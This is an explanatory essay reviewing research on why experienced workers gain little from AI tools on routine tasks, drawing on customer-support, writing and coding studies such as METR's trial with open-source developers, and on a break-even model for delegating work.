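# Why experienced workers may gain little from AI tools on routine tasks

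## What a marginal gain is and how it is measured

Since 2022 many office workers have started using AI tools built on large language models, which are programs that produce text or computer code in response to written requests. Studies mostly find that these tools help on average. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, puts the productivity gains at around 20–60% in laboratory experiments and 15–30% in workplace experiments. But workers who already do a task well often gain much less, and in some studies they gained nothing or did slightly worse.

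The marginal gain from an AI tool is the improvement a worker gets from adding it to the way they already work, compared with doing the same work without it. Suppose a software company gives the same AI assistant to two people who answer customers' technical questions, one two months into the job and the other eight years in. The assistant cuts the newcomer's time on a typical problem from 50 minutes to 40, a marginal gain of 10 minutes, or 20%. The veteran is still much faster, but takes 25 minutes with or without the assistant and so gains nothing. The assistant may well produce a correct answer to every question the veteran gets, but the veteran would have given the same answer just as quickly without it.

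A worker "without it" still has other help. The veteran has saved replies, a searchable manual and a colleague at the next desk. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 researchers who run experiments of this sort. One of them pointed out that programmers had editors that completed words long before AI coding tools, so any gain from the AI is a gain over those editors. The gain can also be negative. Researchers often call it "uplift", but *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a proposed set of standards for such experiments, objects that the word implies an improvement before anyone has measured one.

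### Three uses of "diminishing returns"

Many people would call the veteran's case one of diminishing returns, a phrase with at least two other uses in discussions of AI. Here it mainly means that more skilled workers gain less than less skilled workers from the same tool. It can also mean that each new generation of tools adds less than the last, or that each extra hour of use in a day helps a worker less. For example, a worker may give the assistant the jobs it does best in the first hour and by the fifth have only jobs left that it does badly.

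None of these implies the others. Tools could improve faster every year while experienced workers gained less than newcomers from each tool. An experienced worker's gain per task might be small but stay the same from the first hour to the fifth.

### What counts as experience

An experienced worker is someone with long practice at the task. Researchers cannot observe practice directly, so they use three stand-ins: tenure (time in the job), measured performance before the tool arrived, and familiarity with the particular material. These can classify the same worker differently. A support worker with eight years in the job who moved last month from payroll questions to tax questions has long tenure but little familiarity with the material. A gifted recruit with only four months' tenure may already outperform half the office.

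A skilled worker can also be new to the job. In a field experiment on customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, every participating worker had less than a year of tenure, and the average was about 124 days. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), the paper on that experiment, divides them into five groups by their earlier customer ratings. The top group consists of very good beginners, so its results don't show what an eight-year veteran would gain.

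Tenure and performance tend to go together, since people improve with practice and weak performers often leave. A study that measures only one will therefore pick up some of the other's effect. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), a study of customer support, estimated the effect of each while holding the other constant, which makes its results easier to interpret.

Skill with an AI tool is separate from skill at the work. *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (Anand and Idan, 2026) reports a randomized experiment in which people taught themselves a technical subject with or without a language model. The ability to get useful output from the model, filter it and check it predicted who gained, while grades and prior knowledge did not. The participants were stand-ins for people early in their careers, so the result does not settle anything about veterans, but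 it does show that a person can be an expert at the work and a beginner with the tool. Many people are in this position. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers, who averaged 12 years of programming and 7 months of using AI agents for programming.

### Routine and simple tasks

From here on, a routine task means one the worker does often and by a settled method, whether or not an outsider would find it easy. Economists have traditionally used the word differently, for a task that follows explicit rules someone could write down. That is close to what del Rio-Chanona and colleagues mean by a simple task. They score each task on how much specialised knowledge it needs, how unclear its goal is, how much its parts depend on one another, and how much background the worker has to bring to it. A task that scores high on at least three of these four measures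 is complex, and any other is simple.

Those scores describe only the task, but whether a task is routine also depends on who is doing it. A programmer who has maintained the same large piece of software for ten years may fix faults in it every week. This work is complex by the scoring above because it needs specialised knowledge, a change in one part can break another, and much of the relevant history exists only in the programmer's memory, yet it is routine for this programmer. Writing a short press release is simple by the same scoring, but it is not routine for a nurse who has never written one.

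Over 70% of the experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed used simple tasks. An experiment that gives all participants the same short exercise shows how the tool performs on that exercise, but not whether it helps people with work they have done many times. To find that out, researchers have to observe people doing their own work, or at least record how often each person has met each kind of problem before.

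### From autocomplete to agents

"AI tool" has also meant different things in different years. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) describes the sequence in software, where it is clearest. In June 2022 GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, launched Copilot, which was then an autocomplete tool that proposed the next few lines as the programmer typed. ChatGPT, a chat assistant, followed in November 2022. Programmers asked it questions in ordinary language and copied the useful parts of its replies into their code. By September 2023 Copilot and a rival editor, Cursor, had built the chat window into the editor, so programmers no longer had to copy replies across.

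From early 2025 programmers could use agents under supervision. An agent carries out a multi-step task itself, while an assistant only suggests text, code or answers for the person doing the work. A supervised agent navigates a project, edits several files, runs tests and tries again if they fail, while the programmer watches and approves the changes. In May 2025 GitHub released an agent that works alone on a remote machine. The programmer assigns it a written task and reviews the change it proposes. The distinction between supervised and autonomous use has since become less clear, because products such as OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code can work either way.

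How much of the job the worker still does depends on how independently the tool works. With autocomplete, a veteran still writes the code and can ignore a bad suggestion at a glance. With an agent that works alone, the veteran describes the task, waits, and then checks the result. Any time saved is the difference between how long those steps take and how long the veteran would have needed to do the job.

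Demirer and colleagues estimate how much each generation of AI tools adds, using data from more than 100,000 developers. By their estimates, a developer who made 100 commits (saved bundles of changes to the code) in some period before using any AI would make about 140 with autocomplete, 240 after adding supervised agents, and 280 after adding autonomous ones. Supervised agents add the most, so the gains do not decline steadily with each generation. Commits measure activity, though, and one commit may be worth more than ten others.

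### The kinds of study

Nobody can observe the same person doing the same task at the same moment both with and without the tool. Every method of measuring a marginal gain therefore needs a substitute for the outcome that wasn't observed, and different methods are prone to different errors.

In a randomized trial, researchers assign access to the AI tool by chance, so they can attribute differences in outcomes to the tool. In a laboratory trial, participants work on a set exercise, which gives good control but fairly little realism. In a field trial, they do their ordinary jobs. For example, *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) randomized access among 7,137 workers at 66 firms. Researchers can also randomize by task, so that the same person uses AI on some tasks and not on others.

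Randomization is the best protection against mistaking a difference between people for an effect of the tool, but other problems remain. The researchers whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed worried that people in the group without AI would use it anyway, which is hard to prevent when chatbots are so easy to open. The company that runs the model may change it during the study without telling anyone. Participants also know whether they have the AI, unlike patients who cannot tell a drug from a sugar pill, and their expectations may affect how they work.

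As AI tools become popular, a more serious problem is that some people refuse to work without them. METR (2026) ran a trial in which software developers listed their upcoming tasks and were then told at random whether they could use AI on each. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had left some tasks off the list because they did not want to do them without AI. This creates a selection effect, a bias that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out. The bias can be large. For example, if AI saves 5% of the time on eight tasks and 80% on two others of the same length, the average saving is 20%, but a trial that excludes those two tasks would measure a saving of only 5%.

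Many firms introduce a tool in waves, which is called a staggered rollout. Researchers can then compare the change in output among workers who have just received the tool with the change over the same months among those still waiting. This comparison can be biased if managers choose who gets the tool first. In the customer-support data, workers who later received the assistant were already resolving 2.0 problems an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never did, so the analysis has to follow changes within each worker.

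Ranking workers by last month's results can mislead researchers about how much a tool helps experienced workers. Some workers at the top had a lucky month, and some at the bottom had an unlucky one. The next month both groups drift back towards their usual level, which can make it look as though the tool helped the weak workers and did nothing for the strong ones. The same drift should appear among workers who have not yet received the tool, so researchers can check for it.

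When people choose when to adopt a tool, researchers can use a matched event study. They pair each adopter with a similar person who did not adopt, line up the pairs by adoption date, and see whether the two diverge afterwards. One problem is that a programmer may install a coding tool because a busy month lies ahead. Demirer and colleagues therefore chose partners who were similarly active on the adoption date and over the 12 weeks before it. They took the partners from the same week one year earlier, when undetected AI use was less common. They also ran the same analysis on coding tools that do not use AI, to check that adopting a tool does not by itself produce an apparent gain. These sensible precautions cannot rule out that adopters differ from their partners in some unrecorded way, such as having just started a promising project.

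Surveys are cheap, quick and broad, but respondents must estimate how their last month would have gone without AI, which they never observed. Their answers also depend on whether the question is about speed gain (the change in time needed for a given task) or value gain (the change in the worth of everything the worker produces). METR heard back from about 2% of the people it emailed for its survey, and enthusiasm for AI probably affected who replied.

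Even a sound study covers only one tool, one kind of task and one group of workers, and the tool may be out of date by the time the study is published. Most published estimates still come from autocomplete and chat assistants.

### What an average can hide

Newspapers usually report the average gain, which is a poor guide to what any particular worker gains. Here is an invented team of five support workers, ranked by their output before the firm introduced an AI assistant.

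| Worker | Problems solved per day without AI | With AI | Marginal gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 18.9 | 35% |
| B | 16 | 20 | 25% |
| C | 20 | 23 | 15% |
| D | 24 | 24 | 0% |
| E | 26 | 26 | 0% |
| Whole team | 100 | 111.9 | 12% |

The five workers' individual gains average 15%, but only one of them gains 15%. The team's total output rises by only 12%, because the workers who gain most were producing the least to begin with. A study may correctly report either number. The example is modeled on a real case in customer support, where Brynjolfsson and colleagues found an average gain of 15% and no significant gain among the most skilled fifth of workers.

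A finding of "no significant gain" for experienced workers does not rule out a real gain. An estimate for one fifth of the workers uses only one fifth of the data, so its margin of error is roughly 2.2 times as large (the square root of five). A study that can estimate the average gain to within 4 percentage points can estimate the gain for experienced workers only to within about 9. An estimate of zero for them would then be compatible with a real gain or loss of 8%.

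Researchers disagree about why experienced workers so often show small gains. Some think the tools supply knowledge and good habits that these workers already have. Others think these workers can finish a familiar task in less time than it would take to explain it to a machine and check the result. A third group thinks experience makes the tools more useful, because an expert knows what to ask for and can tell when the answer is wrong. This group attributes the small gains to early tools, users with little practice at using them, or faulty measurement.

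## The view that the tools supply what experienced workers already know

Some economists think experienced workers gain little because the tools suggest methods these workers already use. An AI assistant learns from records of people's work. If the best workers' habits dominate those records, the suggestions will help a newcomer a great deal and give a veteran nothing new. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, says in Stanford HAI's article *Will Generative AI Make You More Productive at Work?* (2023) that highly skilled workers may gain less because "AI recommendations capture the knowledge embodied in their own behaviors".

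### The customer-support study

The main evidence is a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*. It covers 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large American maker of business software. Most worked in the Philippines, and their customers were small businesses in the United States. A chat took about 40 minutes, and the agent spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

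The results come from an AI assistant that ran on GPT-3, a language model that is now six years old. The firm introduced the assistant mainly in the autumn and winter of 2020–21, about two years before ChatGPT appeared.

The firm could not give the assistant to everyone at once. Each agent first had to attend a three-hour online session, only two people ran these sessions, and the budget limited the number of users. As a result, members of the same team started at different times. In October 2020 about 5% of a typical team had the assistant, and by January 2021 about 70% did. The researchers used this staggered rollout to estimate the assistant's effect.

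Because managers chose which agents got access first, the researchers repeated the analysis using the date when anyone on an agent's team first got access. The estimated gain in problems resolved per hour was larger in this analysis. A pilot that randomized access among about 50 agents gave results similar to those of the main analysis.

On average, access to the assistant raised the number of problems an agent resolved per hour by 0.3, from about 2, which is the 15% gain. Chats became 8.5% shorter, and agents handled more of them at once. The share of problems they resolved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed.

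The least skilled fifth of agents resolved 36% more problems per hour. Agents in their first month gained about 0.7 problems per hour, while those with more than a year in the job gained nothing measurable. The most skilled agents spent as long on each chat as before but handled slightly more chats per hour. They resolved a slightly smaller share of problems, and their customers were slightly less satisfied. The longest-serving agents finished chats a little faster, with similar small losses in quality. These losses were statistically significant.

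### How an assistant can spread good methods

The assistant's supplier trained it on past chats, each labelled with results such as whether the agent had solved the problem and how long it took. The supplier gave extra weight to chats by top performers. The model could therefore learn habits that nobody had written down. For example, the best agents tend to ask more questions before proposing a fix, which takes a few minutes at the start but keeps them from solving the wrong problem.

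During a live chat, the assistant gave the agent suggested replies and links to the firm's technical documents. The agent could send a suggestion, edit it or ignore it. A newcomer who sent one could see how the customer reacted and use the same approach next time. After two months, agents who had the assistant from their first day resolved 2.5 problems an hour, while agents without it needed eight to ten months to reach that rate.

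Top agents saw suggestions much like what they would have written anyway. Suppose the assistant suggests a reply that would score 7 out of 10. A newcomer whose own reply would score 4 gains 3 points by sending the suggestion, but a top agent whose own reply would score 8 loses a point by sending it and gains nothing by ignoring it.

Top agents may well have made that last mistake. At first, agents with more than a year of tenure followed 30% of suggestions and those with less than three months followed 37%, but the gap closed within five months. The most skilled agents increased their use of suggestions as quickly as everyone else, although they had less to gain. Brynjolfsson and colleagues propose that the suggestions distracted these agents, or that they accepted an adequate reply to save the effort of writing a better one. *Generative AI in Action* also reports signs that AI disrupted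 the work of top agents at Alibaba.

### Familiar problems, message texts and outages

The same agent might know payroll well and an obscure tax treaty poorly. If the explanation is right, the assistant should help most with problems that the agent rarely sees but that the training data cover well. The results broadly fit this prediction. The assistant shortened chats about payroll, tax and account access, which made up half of the total, by about 10%. It shortened chats on moderately rare subjects by 14%, and those on the rarest by 11%. Even novices know how to handle common problems such as password resets, and the model had few examples of the rarest subjects to learn from.

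Rare subjects differ from common ones in other ways too, so the researchers also looked at how often each agent had handled a subject, holding constant the subject's overall frequency and therefore the model's exposure to it. Chats became 15% shorter on the subjects an agent had handled least and 10% shorter on those the agent had handled most. This difference is probably the best evidence for the view, but the 10% saving is well above zero, which suggests the tools also help agents with subjects they know well. That figure averages over agents of all skill levels, so it may be lower for the best ones.

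The chat transcripts give weaker support. The researchers scored how similar the messages of high- and low-skilled agents were, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical in meaning. The score was 0.55 without the assistant and 0.61 among agents who had it. This difference is larger than it looks, because even a single agent's chats from different months score only about 0.67. The low-skilled agents' writing changed more, as expected if they were adopting the best agents' methods.

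But two people who paste from the same source will sound alike no matter where the source got its material. Some of the change was also that the agents' English became more idiomatic, especially in the Philippines. That is useful, but it has little to do with knowing how to diagnose a software fault.

In an interview for Eastwood's *Workers with less experience gain the most from generative AI*, an article from the MIT Sloan School of Management, Danielle Li, who co-wrote the study, asked whether the newcomers had learned anything or only copied. She compared agents who copy suggestions to drivers who follow a navigation app and never learn the route.

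Software failures occasionally stopped the assistant from working for a few minutes or hours. During these outages, agents still finished chats 15–25% faster than before they had ever used it. The improvement was small among agents who had used the assistant for one month and larger among those who had used it for three. It appeared only among agents who had followed the assistant's suggestions closely from the start, which suggests that they had learned from those suggestions.

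The size of the effect is less trustworthy. Outages were rare, and the time savings during them were larger than the 10–15% savings when the assistant was working. This is probably because the chats that happened to fall in outages were somewhat different, rather than because agents worked faster without the assistant.

### Writing, programming and business problems

Other experiments have also found larger gains for weaker workers, but with tools that had not been trained on the best workers in the same office.

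In *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 professionals two writing tasks each, such as a press release or a delicate email. They had worked in their occupations for about ten years on average. For the second task, half of them could use ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. Professionals from the same occupations graded the results from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT.

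ChatGPT cut the average time from 27 minutes to 17 and raised the average grade. People with low grades on the first task improved their grades and saved time, while those with high grades kept their high grades and saved about 10 minutes, roughly as much as anyone else. The time saved by strong writers is a problem for the simplest form of the view, because someone who already knows how to write a good press release still needs time to write it.

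Participants used ChatGPT to produce text rather than to learn how to write. A third of those with access said they had submitted its first output unchanged, and most of those who edited it spent two minutes or less. More editing did not lead to better grades. Differences between writers shrank largely because they submitted text from the same program. The tasks also suited ChatGPT unusually well, since they required clear, generic writing and no knowledge of a particular company.

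In *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) analysed three randomized trials of GitHub Copilot, then an autocomplete assistant. The trials, from 2022 and 2023, included 4,867 software developers at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Developers who used Copilot completed 26% more pull requests (changes submitted for colleagues to review) per week. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with increases from about 6% to 46%.

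Only the Microsoft trial recorded participants' tenure and seniority. *How generative AI affects highly skilled workers*, another MIT Sloan article, by Walsh, reports gains of 27–39% for recent hires and junior developers and 8–13% for senior ones. Mert Demirer, one of the researchers, told Walsh that they saw little effect for experienced developers. The data are so noisy that the gain for senior developers could be zero or considerable.

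It is also unclear what knowledge Copilot would have passed on. Its makers trained it on public code from GitHub, so it could not have copied the private habits of Microsoft's best developers, but it may have spread common programming practice. A recent hire at Microsoft may also have been programming elsewhere for fifteen years, in which case a suggestion might save them a search for an unfamiliar function without teaching them anything about programming.

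In a newer experiment, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina. Each participant received an email from a fictional boss about a struggling business, such as a cafeteria, and had to work out the cause from a short report and propose a solution. The researchers let about half of them, chosen at random, use an AI assistant based on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025.

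Without AI, participants with more education scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than those with less. (A standard deviation is a measure of how widely scores are spread.) With AI, the gap was 0.139, about a quarter as large. But the more educated participants still gained a lot from the assistant: 0.834 standard deviations, compared with 1.242 for the less educated. The more educated also saved slightly more time, although that difference could be due to chance.

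The experiment supports the claim that AI helps weaker performers more, but it does not show that a veteran gains nothing, because the two groups differed in education and had only about one year's difference in work experience. It also provides only modest evidence of learning. When participants answered follow-up questions without AI, the less educated ones who had used it earlier did 0.171 standard deviations better than those who had not, which is far less than their advantage while using it. A customer-support agent who sees suggestions every day for three months has much more opportunity to learn than someone who uses an assistant for ten minutes.

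*Verified, not generated* (2026), a study of AI learning materials in a university course, argues that AI narrows gaps either when it carries expertise that weaker users lack or when its output on the task is reliably good. The customer support results fit the first case. So, perhaps, does a study of online sales, in which inexperienced agents gained nearly six times as much as experienced ones. The writing experiment fits the second, as does an experiment in which consultants' results converged on tasks that the AI could do well. When the AI does the work itself, experienced workers can still save time, and the quality of their work can also improve if the AI's output is better than their own.

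### Limits of the measure and drift towards the average

The best workers may also show small gains because of how researchers measure performance. A worker who already scores 9.5 out of 10 can gain at most half a point. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (2026) describes a related problem with AI-written medical notes. As the notes improved, their scores bunched near the maximum, and doctors agreed less about which notes were better because there was less difference to judge.

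This cannot explain much of the Argentine result. With AI, only about 13% of the less educated participants and 21% of the more educated scored in the top band. In the writing experiment, the average grade with ChatGPT was about 4.5 out of 7, so most people had room to improve. The quality of ChatGPT's writing was the main limit on their grades.

In customer support, the number of problems resolved per hour has no fixed maximum, but customers need time to type, restart their computers and try a fix, so top agents may already be close to the shortest possible chat. That limit could hide a benefit to these agents, but it could not cause the small declines in their resolution rate and customer satisfaction.

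High and low scorers also tend to drift back towards their usual level. Noy and Zhang's control group, which didn't have ChatGPT, shows how strong this drift was. A control participant who scored two points above average on the first task scored only about 0.8 points above average on the second, and low scorers moved up by a similar amount. Comparing only the first and second grades would therefore have shown the gap narrowing substantially even without AI.

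With ChatGPT, however, the same two-point lead shrank to about 0.3 points. After allowing for drift, these figures and the difference in average grades suggest that ChatGPT added roughly 1.3 points for a writer who started two points below average and 0.2 for one who started two points above. Weaker writers therefore did gain more from ChatGPT, although drift exaggerates the difference in a simple before-and-after comparison.

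The customer-support result also holds up. The researchers averaged each agent's ranking over three months, so one lucky month counted for less. When they split agents into thirds by skill, output rose in all three groups after the assistant arrived, whereas drift toward the average would have lowered the top group's output. The results by tenure are even safer, because a lucky month doesn't change how long an agent has been in the job.

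### Tools trained on something else

A model trained on the work of an office's best workers is unlikely to teach them much. But this limit comes from the training data, so tools trained on different data may not have it.

Experienced workers may gain little from an AI tool whether it learned from other workers or from somewhere else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a study by Kanazawa and co-authors of an AI tool that suggested routes where taxi drivers were likely to find passengers. The tool reduced the time drivers spent searching by 5%, and the least experienced drivers benefited most, presumably because the experienced ones already knew where to look.

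In chess, by contrast, computer programs are far stronger than any human, so even the best players can learn from them. *Who Benefits from AI?* (2024) studied players who used AI to review their past games. More motivated players sought this feedback more often and improved more, but after controlling for this, the feedback itself had no effect on average. The study concludes that access to AI helps only in combination with effort and existing skill. In this case, AI did not help weaker players catch up, even though it was much stronger than all of them. But reviewing a finished game is different from receiving suggestions during a task, so the result is weak evidence about how much an experienced worker would gain from a very strong assistant.

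The view is therefore most convincing when the tool's answer is no better than the worker's own and the worker can produce that answer with little effort. Both conditions probably held for the best support agents using the GPT-3 assistant. The second did not hold in the writing experiment, where even good writers needed nearly half an hour per task without ChatGPT. The first may not hold either when a model has wide general knowledge, for example if a payroll specialist gets a question about foreign tax law.

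### Paying workers for the knowledge the tool copies

If an assistant does spread the methods of the best workers, those workers may receive nothing for a valuable contribution. In the customer-support study, the best agents supplied the examples that made their colleagues faster, but their own output per hour did not measurably rise.

Experienced workers could even lose money. Managers at the firm estimated that bonuses made up 20–40% of a typical agent's pay, and firms in this industry commonly raise their targets when too many people reach them. Suppose the firm pays a bonus to anyone in the invented team of five who solves at least 20% more problems than the team average. Before the assistant arrives, the average is 20 a day, so workers D and E qualify with 24 and 26. Afterwards, the average is 22.4 and the threshold is almost 27, so D and E both lose their bonuses even though they solve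 as many problems as before. The researchers had no data on individual pay, so we don't know whether anything like this happened.

One argument for paying top workers is fairness, since the firm profits from their skill a second time. An employer could reply that it has already paid for the chats. Each agent's contribution would also be difficult to measure, because the model combines patterns from a very large number of chats. If agents were paid each time the assistant reused their phrasing, they might start writing for the model and focus less on the customer.

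I find the argument from incentives stronger.

Top agents are following more suggestions over time, and if they stop working out their own solutions, later versions of the model will have fewer good examples to learn from. This would matter most when the software changes and old answers stop working. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no decline during their study. Agents who started later, with a more recently updated version, gained about as much in their first month as those who started earlier. But the study covered a short period and a fairly stable product.

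One manager told the researchers that some contact centres already ask highly skilled workers to review the AI's suggestions and write better ones. Paying for that work would be simpler than paying royalties on old chats, because the firm can see who wrote each improvement. It would also give the best agents a reason to keep looking for better answers when the AI already offers an adequate one.

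## The view that familiar work is quicker to do than to delegate

A second explanation for the small gains is the time it takes to hand work over. A worker who delegates a task to an AI tool has to describe it, wait, check the result and fix any mistakes. On a short, familiar task, those steps can take longer than the task itself, even if the tool is good at it. This view also explains why some experienced workers become slower. If a tool only repeats what they already know, their speed should stay about the same, but the extra steps can slow them down.

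### The break-even condition

Delegating a task saves time only if:

describing + waiting + checking + (chance of failure × repair time) < time to do the task by hand

The last term on the left-hand side is an average over all tasks. If the tool fails on four tasks out of ten and each failure takes 30 minutes to repair, failures add 12 minutes per task.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an analysis of how to measure the time AI saves, adds up the time a task takes with AI in much the same way. *Management as AI superpower*, a One Useful Thing essay about working with agents, gives the example of a one-hour task that takes the AI a few minutes but takes the worker half an hour to check. Delegating that task makes sense only if the AI is very likely to succeed. A ten-hour task could justify several hours of work with the AI.

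Here are some invented figures, in minutes, for a novice and an expert who delegate the same task.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the task by hand | 60 | 20 |
| Describing it to the AI | 5 | 5 |
| Waiting | 2 | 2 |
| Checking the result | 10 | 8 |
| Repairing a failure | 30 | 15 |
| Total with AI if it fails 40% of the time | 29 | 21 |
| Total with AI if it fails 5% of the time | 18.5 | 15.75 |
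| Total with AI if it never fails | 17 | 15 |

With a 40% failure rate, the novice needs 5 + 2 + 10 + 0.4 × 30 = 29 minutes, which is 31 fewer than by hand, and would save time even if the AI failed every time. The expert needs 5 + 2 + 8 + 0.4 × 15 = 21 minutes. The expert checks and repairs the AI's work faster than the novice does, but still loses a minute because the task takes only 20 minutes by hand. Delegation saves the expert time only if the failure rate is below a third.

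Cutting the failure rate to 5% reduces the totals to 18.5 and 15.75 minutes, so the expert now saves time, but only about 4 minutes. Even if the AI never failed, the expert would still spend 15 minutes describing the task, waiting and checking the result. If the expert could do the task by hand in 12 minutes, greater accuracy alone would not make it worth delegating.

Reviewing AI output can take substantial time even on long tasks. *GDPval* (2025) is OpenAI's test of AI models on realistic professional tasks, which took human experts about seven hours on average. OpenAI announced that models could do these tasks roughly 100 times faster than the experts. As Lijo points out, *GDPval* reports a speedup from GPT-5 of only 1.12–1.39 times once an expert reviews every result and redoes the failures. Review time would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if GPT-5 made no mistakes. One Useful Thing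 estimates that a later model, GPT-5.2, would save an expert about three hours per task, but few routine tasks are as long as those in *GDPval*.

### How much checking is enough

Workers can reduce the minimum time that delegating takes by checking the output less. Lijo imagines two analysts who use the same AI to write a one-page brief that would take 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the source documents, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other only reads the draft and finishes in six. A study that measured only time would show a larger gain for the second analyst, even though someone will later have to deal with the two errors left in that brief.

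Lijo calculates how long a sensible worker would spend checking an AI's draft. If a fault takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair, but someone loses 600 minutes when it is missed, checking saves time only if the AI's error rate is above 5 ÷ (600 − 10), or about 0.85%. Above that rate, the best checking time rises with the logarithm of the error rate, from about 9 minutes when 5% of drafts contain a fault to about 19 minutes when 40% do. More accurate tools should therefore also reduce checking time, which the invented example ignored.

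But the worker has to know the error rate. To be 95% confident that it is below 0.85%, they would need to check 352 drafts of the same kind and find no faults. A clerk who does ten nearly identical tasks a day could do that in about seven weeks. A programmer who rarely sees the same fault twice might never collect 352 comparable cases. The calculation assumes that each draft has at most one serious fault. Lijo has also tested the model only on AI reviewers, so its exact numbers may not apply to people.

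### METR's trial with experienced programmers

The best-known evidence for this view comes from a randomized trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports on 16 programmers who completed 246 tasks on open-source projects (software whose code anyone can read and propose changes to). On average, the programmers had worked on their projects for five years and made 1,500 commits. The projects were about ten years old on average and had more than a million lines of code.

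Each programmer listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a fault or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then used a simulated coin flip to decide whether they could use AI on each task. Because the programmers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't choose easier ones to do with AI. They recorded their working time, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. METR paid them $150 an hour.

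On tasks where AI was allowed, the programmers could use any AI tool or none. They mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models at the time. They used Cursor's agent on about half of these tasks, so the trial covers early supervised agents as well as assistants.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, though METR's confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. The raw averages differ by 34%, but the AI tasks happened to be slightly harder according to the programmers' forecasts, and the 19% figure adjusts for this. Lijo re-analysed the same data and found a slowdown of 19% or 24%, depending on how one defines the average.

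Before starting, the programmers had forecast the opposite, that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still thought AI had reduced it by 20%. METR also described the experiment to 34 economics experts and 54 machine-learning experts, who predicted reductions of 39% and 38%.

The programmers' forecasts of how long each task would take correlated fairly well with the actual times. They could also tell to some extent where AI would be most useful, since it did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of their time. But they were far too optimistic about how much it would help overall.

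### Where the time went

The programmers recorded their screens, and METR had people label the programmers' activity at intervals of about ten seconds. The analysis uses 74 recordings totaling 84 hours. When the programmers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking for information. They spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's output and about 4% waiting for it. They also spent time writing prompts and were idle somewhat more often.

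In *Not So Fast*, a commentary on the trial, Newman (2025) concludes that prompting, waiting and reviewing took more time than the programmers saved on coding and research. Reviewing and waiting alone don't seem to fully explain the result. If a task takes 100 minutes without AI and 119 with it, reviewing and waiting take 13% of the longer time, or about 15 minutes. That is less than the 19 extra minutes, and the programmers also saved some time on coding, so prompting and idle time probably account for much of the rest.

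These percentages are rough because the people labelling the recordings began with the shorter ones. Newman notes that many of the tasks with the largest slowdowns are missing from the breakdown.

### Familiarity with the project

Becker and colleagues considered 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. These were the programmers' familiarity with their projects, unwritten knowledge about the projects, the size and complexity of the code, the AI's unreliability, and the programmers' overoptimism about AI. The trial was too small to separate these causes reliably, and the researchers call this part of their analysis speculative.

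Familiarity matters in the break-even condition because people do familiar tasks faster by hand. To test this, METR asked the programmers to rate each task before they knew whether they could use AI on it. They rated their experience with that type of task, from 1 ("never done") to 5 ("expert"), and how much documentation or other reference material they would need. AI slowed the programmers down more on tasks they knew well and on tasks they could do largely from memory.

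This evidence is helpful because it compares tasks within the same group of experts, but METR collected the ratings only for the later half of the tasks, and Becker and colleagues describe the evidence as moderate. Familiar tasks may also have differed from unfamiliar ones in other ways, such as by involving older and more complicated code.

The programmers' comments fit the pattern. One was using Git hooks (scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code) for the first time and thought the work would have taken three hours longer without AI. Another said that in a specialized part of the code that he maintained himself, "there is no way agent mode can do better than me".

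The knowledge view from the previous section also predicts that AI will help less with familiar tasks. But the time programmers spent delegating better explains why they became slower even though they could ignore the AI.

### Knowledge that nobody has written down

An experienced programmer knows many things about a project that are not in its code or documentation. One participant described a line of code that had to stay because of an odd case involving compatibility with older versions. The programmers knew what data the code would have to handle, but the model lacked this information, and the participant found it very hard to pass on. Another participant compared the AI to a new contributor who edits the wrong part of the code.

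The programmer can either write a longer description that explains all this or leave it out and repair more mistakes. Suppose the expert in the invented example spends 12 minutes on the description instead of 5, and this cuts the failure rate from 40% to 5%. The total is then 12 + 2 + 8 + 0.05 × 15 = 22.75 minutes, which is longer than the 21 minutes with the shorter description or the 20 minutes by hand.

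One objection to this argument is that routine tasks recur, so the expert may be able to write the explanation once and reuse it. If the extra 7 minutes cover ten similar tasks, they add only 0.7 minutes to each, and the average falls to 16.45 minutes, which saves the expert time. I think this is a serious objection when the work is repetitive. It matters less in METR's trial, where the programmers knew the project well but each task had its own difficulties.

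### Large projects and unreliable output

The size of the projects and the AI's unreliability both increase the time lost when the AI fails. Programmers said the AI did worse in large files and sometimes changed unrelated parts of the code, which they then had to find and undo. They accepted fewer than 44% of the changes Cursor's AI generated. One programmer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and writing the code by hand.

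Even the changes they accepted needed editing. All the programmers said they had to modify AI-written code, and 56% said they often made major changes. Three quarters read every line of it. The projects had strict standards, and another developer usually reviewed each contribution, so the programmers could not save time the way Lijo's second analyst did. Their finished work seems to have been about as good with AI as without it. After review, they spent an average of 15 minutes on changes when they could use AI and 9 minutes when they could not, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

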